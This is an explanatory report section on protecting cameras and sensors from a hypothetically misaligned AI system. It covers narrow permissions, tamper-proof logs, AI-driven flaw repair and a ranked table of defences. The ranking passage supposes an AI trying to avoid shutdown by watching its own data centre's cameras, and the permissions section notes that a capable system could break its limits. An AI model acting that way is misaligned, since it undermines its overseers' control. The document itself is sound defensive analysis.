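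### Narrow permissions for AI systems

Encryption doesn't protect against an AI system that its owner has connected to cameras, because the system can already see the pictures. The best protection is to give it less access. An assistant that reports deliveries needs the porch camera but not the one in the nursery, and it can receive pictures without being able to change the camera's settings. A police department could let its software search recordings from a particular street after a reported crime, without giving it permanent permission to follow people across the city.

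A separate system has to enforce these limits. Anthropic's hacking tests showed that instructions don't remove access, so telling the assistant not to look at the nursery camera is weak protection if its login works for that camera. The owner also needs to keep a record of every request, make sure the AI system can't edit it, and have someone read it.

A very capable system might also break through these limits, but it would have to do something its job never requires. A person or another program could recognise that much more easily than a strange request from a valid account. No one has published a test of how well such limits work for AI systems that operate cameras.

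### Using AI to repair flaws

Defenders can use the same skills that make AI systems dangerous. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final round in 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. Each task cost about $152 on average. Models have improved a great deal since then.

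Manufacturers could run such systems on their own code before every update. The systems would help most with fleet platforms, because the company can repair its own servers the same day. They could also find mistakes in access checks like DJI's.

Using AI to repair software flaws does much less for the cameras that cause the most trouble today. Someone still has to deliver the new software, and no company is responsible for a recorder whose manufacturer stopped supporting it in 2015. A newly found flaw in such a device mainly helps attackers. Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore depends on how quickly each side can use what it finds, and that depends largely on whether devices update automatically.

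### An order of priority

The ranking below is a judgement about the risk that a misaligned AI system takes over sensors. It gives extra weight to preventing very large failures and to measures that would still work if new flaws were discovered.

| Priority | Measure | What one action protects | Evidence | Against new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server-side checks and narrow permissions for staff and AI systems | A whole fleet or city network | Repairs clearly closed known failures | Partial, better with end-to-end encryption |
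| 2 | Fewer sensors, shutters and short storage at sensitive sites | One site | Mostly reasoning | Strong |
| 3 | Routers that block incoming connections by default | All of a provider's customers | Surveys of exposed devices | Good, unless the attacker has another route |
| 4 | Automatic updates, and retiring devices without support | Every device of one model | Several large cases | Weak until a repair arrives |
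| 5 | Unique passwords | Every new device of one model | Strong | None |
| 6 | Quarantine by internet providers | One home at a time | A small randomised trial | Cleans up afterwards |
| 7 | Botnet takedowns | Millions of devices, often temporarily | Mixed | Weak |

Protecting sensitive sites ranks second, even though each action there protects few cameras. An AI system trying to avoid a shutdown would learn more from a camera at the entrance to its own data centre than from cameras in 10,000 living rooms, and there are few enough sensitive sites for people to inspect each one. Weak passwords are still dangerous, but fixing them ranks fairly low because most new products already seem to have dealt with the problem.

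The main objection is that this ranking puts a hypothetical attacker ahead of real ones. Criminals and armies are already breaking into cameras, mostly through guessable passwords and old software. The only randomised trial in the table supports a measure ranked sixth. A government wanting to reduce this year's harm would have good reason to start with quarantine and the replacement of old devices.

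That objection holds for a budget aimed at ordinary crime. It is less persuasive against the top two measures, because they also protect people from human intruders. Tighter limits on support accounts would have kept a stranger from watching patients through Verkada's cameras in 2021. The measures also compete less for money than a ranked list suggests. Manufacturers would pay for the server checks and the owners of sensitive sites for the shutters, while the work on old devices would fall mainly to internet providers and governments.
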